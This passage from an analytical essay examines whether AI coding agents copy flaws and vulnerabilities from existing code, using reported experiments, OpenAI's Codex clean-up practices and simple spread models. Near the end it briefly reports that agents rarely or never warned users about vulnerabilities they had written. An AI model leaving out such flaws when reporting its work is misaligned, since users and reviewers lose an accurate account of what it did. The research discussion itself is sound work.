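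Liu and colleagues may already have much of the necessary data, since they recorded the problems in each changed file before and after every commit. They could test whether files that already had broad handlers were more likely to gain one than files in the same repository that had none. They would still not know which other files the agent had opened, because only the session logs show that, and teams rarely publish them.

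### A million lines written by Codex

Development teams can report details that are missing from the public record. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI had Codex write all of a product's code, as well as its tests, documentation and first instruction file. The team started with an empty repository in August 2025. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. The number of engineers directing the work grew from three to seven over that time, and hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product.

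Lopopolo reports that Codex repeated patterns already in the repository, "even uneven or suboptimal ones", and that this made the code drift over time. Apart from a small set of templates that guided the initial setup, Codex had only its own code to imitate, so any copying was mostly from its earlier sessions.

This is a useful observation from people who worked with the code every day, but the model might have written the same poor helper function by default in session after session, without looking at the earlier ones. Lopopolo gives no example of a pattern that spread and no count of how often it happened, so a reader can't tell whether the model was copying existing code or repeating a default.

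At first, the engineers removed the poor code themselves. They spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". This couldn't keep pace with the volume of new code, so the team moved most of the work to automatic processes:

- **Golden principles.** The team wrote firm rules into the repository. One tells agents to use shared utility code instead of writing a new helper each time. Another forbids them to guess the structure of incoming data. They have to check the data where it enters the program or use a library that defines its structure.
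- **Linters.** A linter is a program that checks code against fixed rules. Codex wrote custom linters for the project, which enforce rules about logging, names, file sizes and reliability, as well as which parts of the program may depend on which others. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem.
- **Background tasks.** At regular intervals, Codex searches the repository for code that breaks the principles, updates a quality grade for each area and opens small pull requests with repairs. The team can review most of these in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

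The routine's background tasks remove bad examples before later sessions can read them, and its linters put a written rule into the agent's context when the agent breaks it. Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give some reason to expect the linters to work, since agents almost always followed a written rule even when all the existing code went against it. But a linter can catch only what someone has written a rule for, and while an empty exception block is easy to detect automatically, a missing check on who may see an order usually isn't.

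The rule about shared utilities changes the risk but doesn't remove it. If every handler calls one `lookup` function, any flaw in it affects them all, whereas with ten separate helpers, some might have been safe.

The team first put all its guidance into one large `AGENTS.md` file, which soon filled up with outdated rules that agents couldn't tell from current ones. The team replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent now regularly checks for documents that no longer match the code. Xu and Wu's results on outdated instruction files suggest that this maintenance is worthwhile.

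### How far to trust the report

In *Harness Engineering* (2026), a response to the report published on Martin Fowler's website, Thoughtworks engineer Birgitta Böckeler notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo's remark about copying goes partly against that interest because it admits a weakness in OpenAI's own product, so it is easier to believe than the claim that the clean-up routine works well. The report gives no figures for the amount of poor code before and after the change, and no comparison with a similar project that lacked the routine. OpenAI may still benefit from the remark, because the remedy consists largely of running more Codex tasks.

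Böckeler also says that the measures all aim to keep the code maintainable, and that the report doesn't explain how the team verified that the product does what it should. This is partly unfair, because the report describes agents that operate the application, record videos of a bug before and after the repair, and read logs and performance data. But Lopopolo doesn't say how many faults these checks caught or missed. Agents also do nearly all the code review, and the reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments did little better than guessing on mistakes that had already got past another agent.

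She also complains that the report has too few concrete examples. She found it hard to picture the rule about checking incoming data in practice. The claim about copying also lacks detail. A single pattern, with the dates it appeared in different files and the sessions that had read the earlier files, would have been better evidence than the general statement.

Böckeler doubts that the approach would suit older codebases. OpenAI's team designed its repository around strict rules from the beginning and worked on them for five months. She compares adding such rules to an old project with running a code checker on it for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts. Old projects are also likely to contain many inconsistent examples for agents to copy, so they might benefit most from a clean-up but would also be the hardest to clean up. The OpenAI team says it doesn't yet know whether even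 its own repository's structure will stay coherent over several years.

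## Whether a copied flaw spreads through a codebase

Sun and colleagues warn that once a team accepts a vulnerability, it can become a template for later contributions, and each copy adds another template. A single flaw from an inexperienced developer, a weaker model or an attacker could start this cycle. In their view, even the most capable agents can therefore end up reproducing the security standard of the least careful contributor.

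Their experiments tested one step of this cycle, from existing code to new code, and the rest of the cycle is a prediction. Parts of that prediction are plausible. Two smaller models had written the neighbouring web applications, and more capable agents still wrote less secure code when working beside the insecure ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol copied the insecure block in OpenSC, its version matched the original almost line for line, so the copy would presumably mislead the next agent just as easily.

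The claim about the least careful contributor is harder to support. In the insecure contexts, most or all of the similar code was insecure, so the results don't show what agents do when only one earlier contributor was careless. Secure examples also improved the agents' code, so a careful contributor's work can spread in the same way. In a codebase with both secure and insecure code, the outcome depends on how readily agents follow a pattern that only some of the files contain.

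### More flaws or a larger share

A flaw can spread by appearing in more places or by appearing in a larger share of similar code. A simple calculation illustrates the difference, but it is not a finding from any of the studies.

Take n similar files, of which a share p contain some pattern. An agent adds one more file and writes the pattern in it with probability f(p). On average, np + f(p) of the n + 1 files then contain the pattern:

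expected new share = (np + f(p)) / (n + 1)

The share rises above p only if f(p) is greater than p. If a third of the handlers in a web service join strings, the share rises only if agents join strings in more than a third of new handlers. Even if the share falls, the number of flawed handlers rises whenever f(p) is above zero and nobody removes the old ones.

A flaw can therefore make up a smaller share of a codebase while the number of places to fix grows. Something similar happens in code that people write. *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt* (Levén, Broman and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies in which total technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) grew over time, but its density fell as programmers added cleaner features.

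### Three idioms with three outcomes

Zhu and colleagues measured how often agents adopted an idiom when one or two of the three local files used it. These rates can stand in for f(p). The table uses their combined counts for all four agents, and the expected shares are calculated with the formula.

| Idiom | Adopted when 1 of 3 files had it | Share changes from 33.3% to | Adopted when 2 of 3 files had it | Share changes from 66.7% to |
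|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an error for shared code to handle | 27 of 60 | 36.3% | 42 of 60 | 67.5% |
| Return the identifier as text | 13 of 59 | 30.5% | 49 of 60 | 70.4% |
| Write `is_completed` | 0 of 60 | 25.0% | 1 of 60 | 50.4% |

Central error handling gained slightly from both starting points. Agents adopted it in 27 of 60 runs from the lower starting share and 42 of 60 from the higher one, compared with the 20 and 40 that would keep its share steady. The 27 is only modest evidence of growth, and the 42 is well within the range of chance. Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the idiom in 0 and 5 of 15 runs, fewer than the 5 and 10 needed to keep the share steady, while GPT-6 Sol adopted it in 11 and 13. The same idiom might therefore disappear from one team's repository and become dominant in another's because the teams use different models.

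Text identifiers become less common when one file in three has them and more common when two in three do. If adoption rises in a straight line between these points, text identifiers spread once they are in more than about 48% of files. `is_completed` becomes less common from both starting points, although all 60 new handlers used it when all three local files did. Such a pattern can persist if every file uses it, but one or two files with a different form may be enough to start its decline.

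### Why early files matter most

To see what the threshold could mean for text identifiers, suppose the group of handlers grows from 3 to 30 files. Assume that adoption depends only on the share of existing handlers that return text identifiers, that it follows straight lines between the measured points, and that each step has its average outcome. If one of the first three handlers returns text identifiers, about 5 of the final 30 do, or 16%. If two of the first three do, about 26 of the 30 do, or 88%. In the first case, the share halves, but the number of files returning text identifiers still grows from one to about five.

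Real repositories would vary around these paths. If one file in three uses text identifiers, there is a 22% chance that the next handler does too. Two of four files would then use them, which is just above the estimated threshold, so that single new file would reverse the expected direction. Later files have much less effect, because adding one file to a group of 30 changes the share by at most about three percentage points.

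Mathematicians study processes of this kind as Pólya urns. The classic urn contains balls of two colours, and each time you draw a ball, you return it with another of the same colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, reviews the theory and its applications in biology and economics. In the classic urn, f(p) equals p, so the share tends neither to rise nor to fall. It settles at a value that depends on chance, as *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) explains. An S-shaped curve, like the one for text identifiers, can have two stable shares. According to *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns* (2015), early chance events determine which one the process reaches, and the colour of the first ball has a strong influence.

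### What the calculation assumes

Real flaws may have a lower f(p), because the idioms in the table are harmless and the prompts told agents to follow existing conventions.

The measurements come from a group of three files. Agents may respond differently to ten bad files in thirty than to one in three, even though the share is the same, and they may not open all thirty files.

The calculation also doesn't account for which file contains the pattern. When Zhu and colleagues placed a single text identifier in the handler for creating tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied it in 1 of 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for the update handler and 10 of 15 for the list handler. At the list handler's rate, the pattern's share would grow quickly, but the average over all three positions is 31%, just under the third needed to keep the share steady. The table's figures for one file all come from the list handler,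 so they are probably too high.

### The same calculation for vulnerabilities

The C and C++ experiments give two points on the curve for real vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9 of 100 runs when the similar code was secure and in 58 of 100 when it was insecure. If every failure counts as a vulnerability, f(0) is about 0.09 and f(1) is about 0.58.

When all the surrounding code was insecure, the agent still wrote secure code in 42% of runs, so the insecure share of such a codebase would fall. If more insecure examples never make insecure code less likely, the long-run share must be between 9% and 58%. It would be about 18% if the chance of writing insecure code rises linearly with the insecure share of the surrounding code. With the general security hint, failures fell to 0 of 100 when the surrounding code was secure and 32 of 100 when it was insecure. Under the same linear assumption,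 the insecure share would then shrink towards zero.

This is less alarming than the cycle Sun and colleagues describe, although the number of vulnerabilities would still grow. But the 58% is an average over 20 tasks. If agents copy some flaws nearly always and others rarely, the first kind could persist indefinitely in their part of the code. Nobody has measured what these agents do when secure and insecure examples are mixed, so the straight line is a guess.

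Agents on a wiki provide some support for a straight line. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits of AI agents that had used small public wikis to share answers during timed tests. Each agent worked for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so anything that passed from earlier agents to later ones passed through the pages. For 17 choices between two ways of writing something, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a task, the researchers described an agent's choice with this rule:

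P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A already on the page. The term μ_A is the probability that an agent writes A even if the page contains only B, and μ_B is the reverse. The two terms represent the agent's own habits. Setting P(A) equal to ρ gives the share at which the pattern neither gains nor loses ground:

steady share = μ_A / (μ_A + μ_B)

If A is the insecure form, GPT-5.6 Sol's results correspond to a μ_A of 0.09 and a μ_B of 0.42, which gives the 18% above.

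The formula shows why a clean-up has a lasting effect on some patterns and not on others. If agents have their own habits, the share gradually returns to the same level after a clean-up. If both terms are close to zero, almost every use is a copy, and the earliest examples determine the outcome. On the wiki, the two terms added up to an average of 0.09 for names that agents had coined there and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capital letters. By analogy, misuse of a project's own helper function might depend mostly on early examples, while broad exception handling might return because of the agents' own habits.

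The analogy is loose because choosing between two labels has no security consequences. The wiki's records also show what each agent could see, but not what it read.

### Copies per flaw before a repair

The calculations so far assume that nobody removes anything. A flaw can serve as an example only while it is in the repository, so the time until somebody fixes it matters. The average number of copies that one flaw produces in that time is:

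R = similar tasks per month × chance that a task copies this flaw × months until the repair

Suppose agents do two similar tasks a month, and each task has a 10% chance of copying this particular flaw. Both figures are invented.

| Months until repair | Copies per flaw (R) | Total flaws, including the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 2.4 | Keeps growing |

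When R is below one, each generation of copies is smaller than the last, and the total comes to 1 / (1 − R). When R is above one, each generation is larger. Cutting the repair time from six months to three turns growth into decline here, even though the agents copy as readily as before. Real growth would eventually slow, because the number of new flaws can't exceed the number of new files.

A few slow repairs can determine whether a flaw spreads, because R depends on the average time until repair. In the repositories studied by Liu and colleagues, 22.7% of the problems that AI assistants had introduced were still in the latest version. If problems like these last two years and the rest disappear within a month, the average is about six months. R is then 1.2 with the invented inputs, even though developers fix three-quarters of the flaws quickly.

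Repairs don't stop an agent from writing the flaw when it has no example to copy. If this happens in 5% of the 24 tasks in a year, it adds 1.2 new flaws a year. With repairs after three months, each of these leads to 2.5 flaws in total, so the repository gains three a year.

Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before they delegate new tasks. This leaves fewer flawed examples for the model to copy and less time for the flaws to spread.

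### Barriers to spread

Most copying probably stays within one part of a codebase. In the task manager, agents rarely followed a conflicting example from a sibling part. Similarly, agents in the wiki followed the page in front of them 72% of the time when it favoured a different form from the most recent uses across the wiki. Each page became consistent as a result, but the pages differed from one another. A codebase might likewise contain some areas where nearly every file has a flaw and others where none does.

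The barrier is probably weakest when an agent starts a new part of the codebase, because it has no local code to follow yet. If the agent that writes the first orders handler copies the joined query from the items handler, every later orders handler has that query as a local example to follow.

Written rules can be stronger barriers. Agents nearly always followed them even when all the existing code used the old form, so f(p), the rate at which agents write the old form, stays close to zero however common that form is. But a rule can only cover a flaw that somebody has recognized. The flaws that tests stop are mostly ones that break a feature.

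### Conditions that favour spread

Different agents can share the same habits, as the four in the idiom experiments did when no example was available. On a team of people with different habits, one person's poor idiom is likely to appear alongside code in another style. Agents with the same poor default could introduce it separately in several parts of a repository, where it would become local precedent without being copied from one part to another. A shared good default would instead set good precedents in those places, which could explain why some flaws rarely spread.

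Review may also become less thorough as agents write more code. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents every day, and Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that reviewers who approve changes they don't fully understand can gradually lose their overall picture of the system, so they miss more problems in later changes. The paper illustrates this with an invented example in which an agent adds a cache and queries the database directly from a request handler, although the project's rules require a separate access layer. The code is faster and passes the tests, and nothing in the changed lines looks wrong. The paper does not measure whether review gets worse in this way.

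The agents in the vulnerability experiments rarely or never warned users about the flaws they had written, so agents' own reports do little to make up for limited review.

### Experiments that run for several rounds

No published experiment appears to have planted a flaw in a repository and followed its copies through a series of agents. Some studies follow code through several rounds but measure other things.

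*SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend their own code step by step. Their code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 Python repositories and scored 2.0 times as high on the benchmark's measure of structural erosion. Better prompts reduced the initial erosion by up to 62.3%, but the code still got worse with each extension. If agents were only repeating the quality of their first version, a cleaner start should have kept later versions clean. This suggests that the agents' default habits contribute to the decline, though it doesn't rule out copying.

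In another study, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had models refine the same code repeatedly. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) reports that they found 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in early rounds and 6.2 by rounds eight to ten. Flaws accumulated within one piece of code, but the counts don't indicate whether new flaws resembled old ones. The revised code may also have had more flaws simply because it was longer.

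To test directly whether a copied flaw spreads, researchers could take identical copies of a repository and add a handler to each, flawed in some copies and secure in the others. They would then have an agent add perhaps twenty similar handlers, one at a time and each in a new session, and check each one for the flaw. A third set of repositories with no relevant handler would show how often the flaw appears by default. Because early chance events strongly affect the outcome, each condition would need many separate repositories rather than one long series of additions.

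### How people respond to bad code

Programmers copy flaws too. Levén and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, who submitted 51 solutions. The developers extended small Java systems by adding a new room type to a booking system or a new ticket type to a commuter ticket system. Each system had a clean version and a version with vague variable names and duplicated logic wherever the researchers could put them. Most participants worked on one clean system and one flawed one.

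In the poor versions, developers were about twice as likely to duplicate existing logic and more than five times as likely to give a variable a vague name. These estimates are for a developer with ten years of experience, but experience had little effect on either result.

The developers' new code also triggered more than twice as many SonarQube warnings, even though the researchers had excluded rules for problems they measured separately, such as duplication. They conclude that imitation alone can't explain the effect. In the agent experiments, though, one class of insecure code had little consistent effect on other classes. Perhaps people take poor code as a sign that quality doesn't matter in the project, while agents mostly copy the specific pattern, but the two experiments studied flaws too different to confirm this.

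Some of the developers' reasons sound like those that agents give. One said "it's important to follow the style of the code already there to reduce bugs". Others described losing enthusiasm for the task, and one only wanted to get the tests to pass. But bad code also led some developers to remove flaws they might otherwise have copied. The instructions allowed participants to change other parts of the system, and most of those interviewed did. One said the problems set off a "refactoring spree". Interviewees were probably keener than the average participant, so their behaviour may not be typical.

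Levén and colleagues also review field research. In a 2020 study, de Sousa and colleagues learned from interviews that inexperienced developers spread poor error handling by copying what was already in the codebase. In a 2015 study, Tufano and colleagues found that new design problems in existing projects usually appeared close to older ones. The second result is weaker evidence of copying, because problems might cluster in difficult parts of a program for other reasons.

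The Java experiment also covers only one step, and its participants came largely from the researchers' own networks and companies near Gothenburg. The estimate for SonarQube warnings is uncertain enough that the true effect could be very small. No study has given people and agents the same tasks, so we don't know whether people or agents copy flaws more readily. The two Java systems are public, so researchers could run agents on them.

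Even if agents and people are equally likely to copy a flaw in any one task, agents could spread it faster because they complete more tasks before anyone finds it. In a made-up example where each similar task has a 10% chance of copying the flaw and the team fixes it after three months, two similar tasks a month lead to an average of 0.6 copies per flaw, while ten lead to three. To keep the average at 0.6 with ten tasks a month, the team would have to find and fix each flaw within about 18 days.
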